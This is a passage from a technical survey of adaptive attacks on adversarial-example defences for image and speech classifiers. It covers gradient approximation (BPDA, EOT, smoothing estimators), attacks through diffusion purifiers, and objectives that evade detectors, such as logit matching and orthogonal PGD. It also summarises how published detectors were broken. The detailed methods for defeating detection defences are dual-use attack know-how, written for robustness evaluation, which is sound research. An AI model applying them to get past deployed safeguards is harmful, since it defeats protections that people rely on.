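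The identity isn't a suitable stand-in for every transformation. If it replaced a rotation, the gradient wouldn't be rotated back, and the attacker would change the wrong pixels. Rotation has a usable derivative, so the attacker can use that and substitute a stand-in only for a step such as rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues also trained neural networks to imitate individual transformations and used those as stand-ins.

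These methods suit most of the transformations in consistency-based detectors, because mild blur, noise and compression are close to the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compared several defences on clean images and found that averaging filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG compression changed the images little. Diffusion models made larger, structured changes, which the paper gives as the reason BPDA works much less well on diffusion models.

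### What to do when there is no good stand-in

A network can also have discontinuities throughout its layers. k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, and the output jumps. Its developers intended this to make gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the loss near clean images and found plateaus separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the input. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the next jump. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

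The remedy is to measure how the loss changes over a wider area. If $\delta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta, y)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\delta\, L(x+\delta, y)\big].$$

The right-hand side needs no derivatives. The attacker adds random noise to the image many times, records the loss each time, and averages the noise patterns, giving more weight to those that produced a higher loss. In the rounding example with $\sigma = 0.03$, this would give a slope of about 3.5 for a pixel at 0.48, near a threshold, and almost zero for one at 0.33, whereas the identity gives both a slope of one.

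To attack k-Winners-Take-All, Tramèr and colleagues estimated each gradient from 20,000 random perturbations, whose standard deviation equalled the perturbation budget of 8/255. They ran the attack for 100 steps. The defence's developers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network with standard training and 50.0% for one with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues' attack reduced these to 0% and 0.16%. Adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust than adversarial training alone.

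They describe the method as finite differences, which compare loss values, but their formula averages gradients at the perturbed images. The two can give different results if the loss jumps. With rounding, every gradient is zero, so the average is also zero, even though the loss changes when a pixel crosses a threshold. With k-Winners-Take-All, the loss has a nonzero slope between jumps, so averaging gradients could still be informative.

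This kind of search takes two million evaluations for one image if it runs for 100 steps with 20,000 perturbations per step. Some black-box attacks need even less information and use only the final label. Tramèr and colleagues say that these can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. Discrete text outputs raise a similar difficulty because a chatbot's answer changes by whole words.

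Sometimes the attacker can avoid the difficult component. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose final stage computes $\log(\exp(y))$, which is mathematically equal to $y$ but makes the gradients numerically unstable. They removed that stage and the defence failed.

Reparameterization is another way to avoid the component that can't be differentiated. If a defence moves each image to the nearest output of a generative model, the attacker can search directly among the generator's outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner first considered this approach for Defense-GAN, the defence they defeated only partly. The real defence didn't reliably find the nearest output, so it altered the attack images too. The researchers used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of MNIST images.

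### A transformation designed to resist BPDA

In *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, Xiao and Zheng (2019) set out to build a transformation with no good differentiable stand-in. Their defence runs its own adversarial attack on every image before classifying it, taking 13 steps from a random starting point to try to fool a small, separate network. This attack may change each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the real attacker's limit of 0.031. They train the main classifier on images transformed the same way, so it learns to recognize them.

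Two features make BPDA difficult. Each of the 13 steps contains operations without a useful derivative, and the errors of the approximations used in their place build up across steps. BPDA still found adversarial examples with one or two steps, but hardly any with more than about five. The transformation's output is also far from its input, even when averaged over the randomness. Xiao and Zheng varied this distance by changing the small network. When the averaged output was within 0.005 of the input, BPDA with the identity reduced accuracy to 30.6%. At a distance of 0.272, accuracy stayed at 80.5%. They also trained a neural network to imitate the transformation, but it didn't generalize to new images, and attacks through it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

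They report a worst-case accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.7% for an adversarially trained classifier. The results for individual attacks make this comparison seem less reliable.

| Attack | Adversarially trained classifier | Xiao and Zheng's defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| Transfer from another network | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| HopSkipJump (black-box) | 72.1% | 82.0% |
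| GenAttack (black-box) | 78.4% | 81.9% |
| Best gradient attack | 42.7% (PGD) | 80.2% (BPDA) |

The three attacks that use no gradients of the target left the adversarially trained classifier with at least 72% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 42.7%. The three attacks therefore missed many adversarial examples on that classifier, and they may have missed as many on the new defence. The only strong attack in the table is the gradient attack, and Xiao and Zheng designed their transformation to defeat it. A transfer attack also did better than BPDA on their defence, and this is one of the five warning signs.

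Xiao and Zheng tried using finite differences to estimate the transformation's derivatives one pixel at a time, but the estimates either vanished or fluctuated severely. They didn't report trying a search like the one that defeated k-Winners-Take-All, which measures the final loss under thousands of changes to the whole image. No independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared, so the 78.1% figure comes only from the developers' own tests.

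### Gradients through diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification, as in DiffPure, combines several of these difficulties. It adds noise to the input, then uses a neural network to remove it over dozens or even hundreds of steps. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) names three obstacles for an attacker: exploding or vanishing gradients, randomness and memory use. Every step can be differentiated, but ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of all of them, so a graphics processor soon runs out of memory.

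Researchers therefore approximated the gradient. DiffPure's figure of 70.64% comes from the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient with little memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) proposed a surrogate that removes the noise in fewer, longer steps. *ADBM* (2024) describes the adjoint attack as flawed and the surrogate as an improvement that still doesn't compute the full gradient.

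Gradient checkpointing can compute the gradient through a whole diffusion-based defence. During the forward pass, the attacker saves only the image and random noise from each step. During the backward pass, the attacker recomputes one step at a time, calculates its gradient, and multiplies the gradients together. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method to differentiate the whole defence. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) found that checkpointing kept memory use constant and roughly doubled the running time.

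Du and colleagues also ran BPDA and exact gradients against the same defences, with 20 EOT samples per step, a budget of 8/255 and the same 510 CIFAR-10 images. The third defence in the table cleans images with an energy-based model, repeatedly making small changes to an image so that the model scores it as more natural.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Under BPDA | Under exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
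| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete diffusion | 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy-based model | 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

A tester who relied on BPDA would have overestimated the accuracy of each defence by more than 40 percentage points. The energy-based defence lost nearly all its apparent robustness. The diffusion defences kept some, but less than the 47% that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured for adversarial training at about the same budget. Their measurement used a different network and more images. In a test on only 100 ImageNet images, Du and colleagues' attack left DiffPure with 22% accuracy on one network, where its developers had reported 40.93%.

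When a defence is random, an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have succeeded through a lucky draw, even if its gradients are exact. DiffAttack had reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues reran the attack and averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 new purifications of each resulting image, accuracy was 61.57%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.75%, measured the same way.

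*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) and *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) both argue that testing a single purification makes a defence look too robust, because an attacker can submit the same image again. If an image fools the classifier 30% of the time, ten attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The same image might count as a failed attack if the results are averaged over 50 purifications. The appropriate measure depends on whether the deployed system averages many purifications, which takes many times the computation, and whether it lets attackers retry.

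The remaining accuracy may also reflect the limits of the attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging gradients over all purifications can weaken an attack because the gradients may conflict, so their attack targets the vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues developed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. The attack has no fixed pixel budget, so that figure isn't comparable with the ones above. *TARO* also proposes a new purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to the same attack.

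Exact gradients are still slow to compute. *Keep It Real* (2025) first trained a surrogate neural network for a diffusion purifier, which took about 2,000 hours of processor time and didn't produce a successful attack. Computing gradients through the entire defence worked, but an experiment that started with 64 images occupied two high-end processors for two days. Some developers therefore still use approximations. *NADD* (January 2026) uses the surrogate method, and *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) uses BPDA with EOT because backpropagating through the purifier is too demanding. Nobody has shown that BPDA misses as much on audio as on CIFAR-10, but the robustness measured this way is only an upper bound until someone runs the exact attack.

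## How is evading the detector written into the attack's objective?

EOT and BPDA help an attacker compute the gradient of an objective, but the attacker still has to choose the objective. To get past a detector, an input $x'$ has to meet three conditions at once:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon,\qquad C(x')=t,\qquad D(x')\le\tau.$$

To evade the detector, an adversarial image has to stay within the perturbation budget, make the classifier output the target class $t$, and keep the detection statistic below the threshold. PGD enforces the first condition by clipping pixel values, so its objective only has to handle the second. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out that there is no simple way to enforce the third condition by clipping, because the set of images that a detector accepts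 has a complicated shape. The attacker therefore has to combine the classifier and the detector in one objective, or alternate between separate objectives for each.

A poorly chosen objective can make a weak detector look strong. Sometimes gradient descent makes no progress on the objective, even though images that meet all three conditions exist. In other cases it optimizes the objective well, but the detector still catches the resulting image.

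### Treating "adversarial" as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, which they could attack as if it were an ordinary classifier. Let $s(x)$ be a score that is positive when the detector flags $x$ and negative when it doesn't. For a classifier with $K$ classes, they defined

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i\le K,\\[2pt] \big(1+s(x)\big)\,\max_{j\le K} Z(x)_j & \text{if } i=K+1.\end{cases}$$

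The first $K$ values of $G$ are the classifier's own logits, and the last is the logit for a new class, "adversarial". If the highest classifier logit is 9, for "cat", and the detector's score is 0.5, the new class's logit is 13.5 and $G$ outputs "adversarial". If the score is −0.5, the new logit is 4.5 and $G$ still outputs "cat". As long as the highest classifier logit is positive, $G$ outputs "cat" only for images that the classifier labels "cat" and the detector accepts. The attacker can then replace $Z$ with $G$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack and leave everything else unchanged.

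This attack worked on a detector that was a second neural network trained to recognize adversarial images. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose by less than 5%.

Carlini and Wagner chose this function over many others that also rank the classes correctly because it is mostly linear in the logits, so its slope doesn't vary much. The best value of the weighting constant $c$ in their attack is roughly one divided by the size of the loss gradient, so no single constant suits two places where the gradient differs by a factor of a thousand.

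### Adding a penalty for detection

The attacker can also keep the classifier's loss and add a second term for the detector. Carlini and Wagner did this with a detector based on kernel density, another proposal by Feinman and colleagues. It measures how close an image is to the training images of the class that the classifier assigned to it:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

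Here $X_t$ is the set of training images with label $t$, and $h$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The detector flags images whose density is too low. This detector isn't consistency-based, but the same kind of penalty works for any statistic with a usable gradient.

The attack minimizes

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_D(x')\big),\qquad \ell_D(x')=\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-b,\ 0\big).$$

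The first loss, $\ell$, is the usual margin loss. The penalty $\ell_D$ is zero once the image's density is high enough, and the attack then stops distorting the image to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner set $b$ to the median of $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ on the training set, so the penalty is zero when the attacked image looks at least as typical as half of the training images. The logarithm keeps the penalty on a manageable scale, since density can vary by many orders of magnitude. Against a consistency-based detector, the corresponding penalty would be $\max(D(x')-b, 0)$, with $b$ somewhat below the threshold $\tau$.

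The attack ran in two phases. The first left the detector out of the objective and found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. The second started from that image and minimized the full objective until the detector accepted the result. Splitting the search lets the attacker use one value of $c$ to fool the classifier and another to evade the detector.

The attack worked on MNIST's handwritten digits, but the detector made it considerably harder. The average distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people can start to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from.

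The attacker didn't need the defender's data either. To save time, Carlini and Wagner estimated the density from 100 random training images. The attack succeeded at the same distortion even when the attacker had only a 5% share of the data that the defender had not used.

### Why the combined function failed against dropout

The dropout detector flags an image if the variance $U(x)$ across the network's random runs exceeds a threshold $\tau$. It caught 75% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the combined function, using $s(x)=U(x)-\tau$. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images.

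They traced the failure to computing $U$ from probabilities instead of logits. Suppose there are two classes, and half of the random runs favour "cat" by 10 logits while the other half favour "dog" by 10. The variance is then about 0.5, close to its maximum. If the attacker reduces the lead of "dog" from 10 to 9 in the second half of the runs, the probability of "cat" in those runs rises only from 0.005% to 0.012%, and $U$ falls by less than 0.0001. Reducing the lead from 1 to 0 lowers $U$ by 0.14, more than a thousand times as much. The objective is therefore almost flat where the runs disagree most, which is where the attack most needs a gradient. A constant $c$ large enough to make the step from 10 to 9 worthwhile would be far too large for the step from 1 to 0.

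For their second attempt, Carlini and Wagner left $U$ out of the objective altogether. They sampled $n$ networks, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and added up their margin losses $\ell_i$:

$$\ell'(x')=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(x').$$

In the toy example, a run in which "cat" trails by 10 logits adds 10 to this loss, and closing the gap by one logit lowers the loss by one, whether "cat" trails by 10 or by 1. As in EOT, if enough sampled networks output "cat", a newly sampled one probably will too, and the variance will be small.

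The new objective succeeded 98% of the time but needed more distortion. On MNIST, the distortion rose from 2.05 without the detector to 3.68, and the changes were close to noticeable. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors, and this was the only one they did not consider completely broken. An image that works for almost any set of missing units is nearly as hard to find as one that transfers to a separately trained network. On MNIST, the images transferred to such a network 90% of the time.

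A tester who used only the first objective would have reported a 60% detection rate against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The attack would still have counted as adaptive because its objective included the detector.

### A detector that catches overconfident attacks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a consistency-based detector that EOT alone doesn't defeat. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Let $y$ be the class that the classifier assigns to the image, and let $m_i(x)=Z(x)_y-Z(x)_i$ be the margin by which it leads another class $i$. For noise $\delta$, the detector computes the average change in the lead of $i$ over $y$:

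$$\begin{aligned}D_i(x)&=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\Big[\big(Z(x+\delta)_i-Z(x+\delta)_y\big)-\big(Z(x)_i-Z(x)_y\big)\Big]\\&=m_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[m_i(x+\delta)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The statistic is therefore the clean margin minus the average noisy margin. The detector standardizes this difference using its mean and spread on natural images, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $i$. The table shows what the detector catches, using invented margins.

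| Input | Clean margin | Average noisy margin | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Attack that stops near the boundary | 0.5 | −4 | 4.5 |
| High-confidence attack | 40 | 10 | 30 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector would accept the benign image and flag both attacks. The near-boundary attack fails because noise changes its label. The high-confidence attack keeps its label under noise, so a detector that compared only labels would miss it. This detector flags it because noise can greatly reduce its margin of 40.

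On CIFAR-10, the statistic flagged 99.1% of ordinary PGD attacks on a wide residual network and only 0.2% of clean images. Closeness to the decision boundary doesn't explain this result. Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were, on average, farther from the nearest boundary than natural ones (0.37 versus 0.27).

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector. The attack combined PGD with EOT, using 100 noisy copies per step and the same kind of noise as the detector. The detection rate fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They borrowed this approach from the successful attack on dropout, and reported that backpropagating through the detection test itself worked less well. They concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence couldn't evade it.

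Tramèr and colleagues argue that the averaged attack did so poorly because nothing in its objective keeps the clean and noisy margins close together. PGD pushes the classifier to be as confident as possible in the wrong class, which produces abnormally large clean margins. Averaging over noise raises the noisy margins too, but the gap can remain large. In the invented example, EOT might raise the noisy margin of the high-confidence attack from 10 to 25. The statistic would fall from 30 to 15, still far above the threshold. More samples or more steps wouldn't fix this, because the attack already maximizes its objective well. In their terms, the loss function is not consistent, because higher values don't always mean a stronger attack.

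### Matching the logits of a benign image

An attack that evades this detector needs to be about as confident as a benign image, and about as stable under noise. Tramèr and colleagues achieved the first by copying a real example. To turn a dog into a "cat", they picked a benign photograph $x_t$ that the classifier labels "cat" and minimized

$$\lVert Z(x')-Z(x_t)\rVert_2^2.$$

A margin of 40 no longer helps the attack. If the cat photograph has a margin of 8, the attacked image gets a margin of about 8, and the noise can reduce it by much less than it could reduce a margin of 40.

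They ran this attack on CIFAR-10 with the developers' code and a perturbation budget of 8/255. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A larger version of the detector, which combined ten kinds of noise and needed thousands of noisy copies per image, caught 10%. Each added kind of noise is another chance to flag a benign image, so the larger detector needs more lenient thresholds to keep its false positive rate fixed.

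Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the logit-matching objective, so that the noisy copies also had to match the benign logits. This made the clean and noisy margins nearly equal. The attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate for benign images. When EOT averaged the standard loss, the detector had still caught 71.4% of attacks, because averaging can't correct an objective that rewards a detectable property.

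In *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran independently developed a very similar attack. They averaged the logits of all validation images in each class, once without noise and once with it, and made the attacked image match both averages instead of copying one benign image. They tested the detector at four noise levels on CIFAR-10, with a different network but the same budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of attacks the detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

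| Noise level | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Logit matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The standard and averaged attacks both aimed for a logit margin of 50 ($\kappa=50$). A lower margin would probably have made the averaged attack harder to detect, but Hosseini and colleagues don't report results for one. Their results show that averaging is a poor way to correct overconfidence, but they don't show that every averaged attack must fail.

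They also tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network to recognize attacks from an image's clean and noisy logits, with logit-matching attacks included in its training data. It caught 62.7% of such attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. When they added the new detector's loss to the attack's objective, the detector caught 1.7%. They then retrained it for 25 rounds, each time on fresh attacks against its latest version. The final detector caught 83.1% of logit-matching attacks, but only 2.9% of those that targeted it directly.

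All of these attacks need gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) noted that nobody had yet studied this detector against attackers who can only query it.

### When the two gradients oppose each other

Logit matching avoids a conflict between fooling the classifier and evading the detector by giving the attack one target that does both. If no such target is available, the attacker may have to minimize a weighted sum, $\ell(x')+\lambda D(x')$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score after the detector accepts the image, while the classifier still gives the correct answer. If $\lambda$ is too small, the attack keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong class while the detector still flags the image. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The right weight isn't known in advance and may change during the search.

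Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, uses only one gradient at a time, so that no step works on a condition the image already meets. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's loss while the classifier's answer is not $t$, and the gradient of the detector's score when it is.

The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step can undo much of the previous one. Orthogonal gradient descent removes the conflicting part. If $g_C$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss and $g_D$ the gradient of the detector's score, a step on the classifier uses

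$$g_C-\frac{g_C\cdot g_D}{\lVert g_D\rVert^2}\,g_D,$$

which is the part of $g_C$ at right angles to $g_D$. For a small enough step, the detector's score hardly changes. A step on the detector swaps the two gradients. The formula printed by Bryniarski and colleagues projects onto the wrong gradient, and *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats it. Taken literally, it only rescales the original gradient, although the text around it makes the intention clear.

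A toy example shows when this helps. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier and the best direction for evading the detector have a cosine of −0.8, so they largely oppose each other. The table shows the progress from a step of length one, where 1 is the maximum possible.

| Direction of the step | Progress on classifier | Progress on detector |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 1 | −0.8 |
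| Sum, with gradients of equal length | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Sum, with the detector's gradient ten times as long | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| Classifier, orthogonal to detector | 0.6 | 0 |

Alternating two unmodified steps gains only 0.2 on each objective, while alternating two orthogonal steps gains 0.6. Two steps along a well-balanced sum of the objectives gain slightly more, 0.63. Orthogonal steps are still useful because they don't depend on choosing the right weight, and a badly weighted sum can move the image back towards the correct class.

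Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector is the closest of the four to a consistency check. It compares the classifier with a second network that first applies a wavelet transformation to the image. The table shows the share of targeted attacks that fooled both classifier and detector, at a budget of 0.01 and a false positive rate of 5%.

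| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Steganalysis (SPAM) | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At a budget of 0.031, the orthogonal and selective attacks both succeeded almost every time wherever they were run. At the smaller budget, the orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one against Dense Layer Analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack blindly, since other defences may call for other objectives. Researchers still use these methods. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that match images with text, was tested against attacks with a weighted detector term and against selective gradient descent.

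### Do opposing gradients protect a detector?

Some developers have presented the conflict between gradients as a defence. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) introduced BEYOND, which compares an image with 50 altered copies. It checks whether the copies get the same label and whether a separate network represents them similarly. The paper argues that fooling the label check takes a large perturbation while passing the similarity check requires a small one, so the gradients cancel when an attacker optimizes for both.

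When gradients cancel, the particular sum they come from is no longer useful, but some image may still pass both checks. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) compares BEYOND with its own detector under orthogonal PGD. It reports robust accuracy, here the share of correctly classified images for which the attack either fails to fool the classifier or gets caught. At a false positive rate of 5%, BEYOND's robust accuracy was 88% at a budget of 0.01 and 14% at 8/255.

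The detector of Yun and colleagues checks for inconsistencies between a network's layers and for unstable outputs under learned transformations. On 1,000 successful PGD examples, they measured the conflict between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for evading the layer check. The two gradients had a median cosine of −0.76 and opposed each other on 99.8% of the images. This conflict is substantial, but at the median cosine, each gradient keeps about 65% of its length after the component opposing the other is removed.

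Their detector had a robust accuracy of 33.7% under orthogonal PGD at a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. An ordinary weighted sum reduced it further, to between 20.7% and 23.4% for the three weights they tried. Orthogonal PGD, the newer technique, was the weaker attack here, and testing with it alone would have overstated the detector's robustness.

### Robustly trained classifiers

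The attacks on Roth and colleagues' detector used classifiers with standard training, whose logits an attacker can change almost at will. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, on an adversarially trained classifier, it is difficult to make one image match the logits of an image from another class, so they expect that logit matching would probably fail there. They leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier, and whether a better attack exists, perhaps one that includes the clean margin more directly in its objective.

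Yun and colleagues provide some evidence from a different detector. When they combined it with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted-sum attack rose from 20.7–23.4% to 93.3–93.6%, at the same budget and false positive rate. A plausible reason is that the attacker needs most of the budget to fool the classifier, which leaves little for evading the detector.

The figure counts only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the clean accuracy of a wide residual network from 96.2% to 87.3%. If a classifier with 87% clean accuracy kept 93% of its correctly labelled images safe, it would protect about 81% of all images.

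The attack may also have been too weak. Yun and colleagues used the same three weights for both classifiers, but an adversarially trained classifier usually has a flatter loss, so a weight that suited the standard classifier could emphasize the detector too much. They report no logit-matching attack and leave stronger attacks on the detector and repeated restarts to future work.

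## How have published adversarial-example detectors fared against adaptive attacks?

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers attacked about twenty published detectors, using an attack objective written for each one. Nearly all lost most of their protection, although a few forced the attacker to change the image considerably more.

### The first ten detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Six did much worse than expected even against zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know a detector is in use, when those attackers used a strong attack. Several developers had tested their detectors with weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. Against attackers with perfect knowledge of the detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple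 datasets.

Grosse and colleagues' detector gives the classifier an extra output class called "adversarial" and retrains it on ordinary images mixed with adversarial examples. On MNIST digits, it caught 98.5% of zero-knowledge attacks and correctly classified half of the rest. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network, with an ordinary digit as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ distortion rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Retraining helped the network recognize adversarial examples made for the original network, but it was still vulnerable to new ones made for the retrained network. Even an attacker who trained a substitute network on separate data succeeded 98% of the time.

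Metzen and colleagues attached a second network to the classifier's inner layers to detect adversarial inputs. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. An attack that targeted both networks evaded it completely. This raised the distortion by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still invisible.

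The 3-by-3 blur that undid 80% of low-confidence zero-knowledge attacks is the most direct test of the fragility assumption. Averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding a layer to the front of the network, so an attacker can optimize against the blurred classifier $F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the average distortion didn't increase. The earlier attacks were fragile under blur only because they hadn't been optimized to survive it.

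Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on the observation that adversarial digits differ from natural ones along directions in which natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of MNIST images, which are almost always blank. Standard attacks change border pixels slightly, and an attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no blank borders.

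### Feature squeezing, MagNet and combined detectors

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy. A simplified version without the colour reduction had an overall accuracy of 98.8% on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10 against zero-knowledge Carlini-Wagner attacks.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that an attack on the full version succeeded on every image tested. The attack took gradients only through the original and smoothed copies, because BPDA, which can handle the colour reduction, did not exist yet. It ran the full detector on the images the optimizer produced along the way and kept those that passed.

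The attack needed much more distortion than one on an unprotected classifier. The average rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.601 on CIFAR-10. The paper calls the MNIST distortion very small, but Carlini and Wagner thought that people could start to notice changes of 3.81 on the same digits. A better attack might need less distortion. On CIFAR-10, fooling the classifier after colour reduction alone took a distortion of 0.945, more than evading the whole detector. An image that evades the whole detector should nearly always fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so the search against colour reduction must have missed less distorted images that would have worked.

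In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded the feature squeezing detector on both datasets by using stronger settings of existing attacks, without a new objective. They report minimal visual distortion.

*MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. It flags an image that differs too much from its reconstruction, and classifies the reconstruction if the image passes. On CIFAR-10 it also checks consistency by comparing the classifier's outputs on the image and its reconstruction. The paper predicts that MagNet will generalize well because it wasn't trained on any particular attack. It claims robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters but not those of the autoencoders.

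Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet under that assumption. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled the classifier and passed the detector with all of them. They made their own detectors stricter than the real ones so that the images would pass with a margin. The images worked against the defender's 16 unseen autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. The distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. As in EOT, an attacker who can sample similar autoencoders doesn't need to know which one the defender will use.

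Combining several weak detectors also gave limited protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes attacks on two combinations. In the first, called specialists+1, one classifier handles all ten digits, others handle subsets of them, and the defense treats disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. For every image, the attack made all the relevant classifiers output the same wrong digit, with 81% more distortion than was needed to fool a single classifier.

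The second combination flagged a CIFAR-10 image if any of three unrelated detectors did. Evading all three raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. The paper suggests that this was easy because attacks on one detector often fool the others, but its results are uneven. Attacks on the other two detectors fooled the kernel-density detector more than 90% of the time, which is unsurprising because it had already failed on CIFAR-10. Attacks transferred between 18% and 51% of the time in the remaining pairings.

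### Thirteen defences in 2020

By 2020, most developers were testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether those tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences, each illustrating a distinct idea. If two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defence they chose, whatever the result.

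Adaptive attacks substantially weakened all thirteen defenses tested. Twelve of the development teams replied when contacted, and all twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. Most of the defenses were classifiers meant to resist attacks, like k-Winners-Take-All, but several were detectors, including Roth and colleagues' "The Odds are Odd" and two others that also check for consistency.

### Temporal Dependency

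Temporal Dependency, by Yang and colleagues, detects attacks on speech recognition. It transcribes a whole recording, then only the opening part, and checks how closely the second transcript matches the beginning of the first by counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. The opening part can be half of the recording or a random share between 20% and 80%. The method relies on the assumption that an attack tuned to the full recording will fail when some of it is missing.

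Yang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, one of which was almost exactly what Tramèr and colleagues would have tried. It optimized the recording so that the full version produced the attacker's phrase and the opening part produced the beginning of that phrase. But it often failed even with no limit on distortion. An attacker with no such limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original, so Tramèr and colleagues were confident that something was wrong with the test. The attack's code wasn't public, and they couldn't identify the problem.

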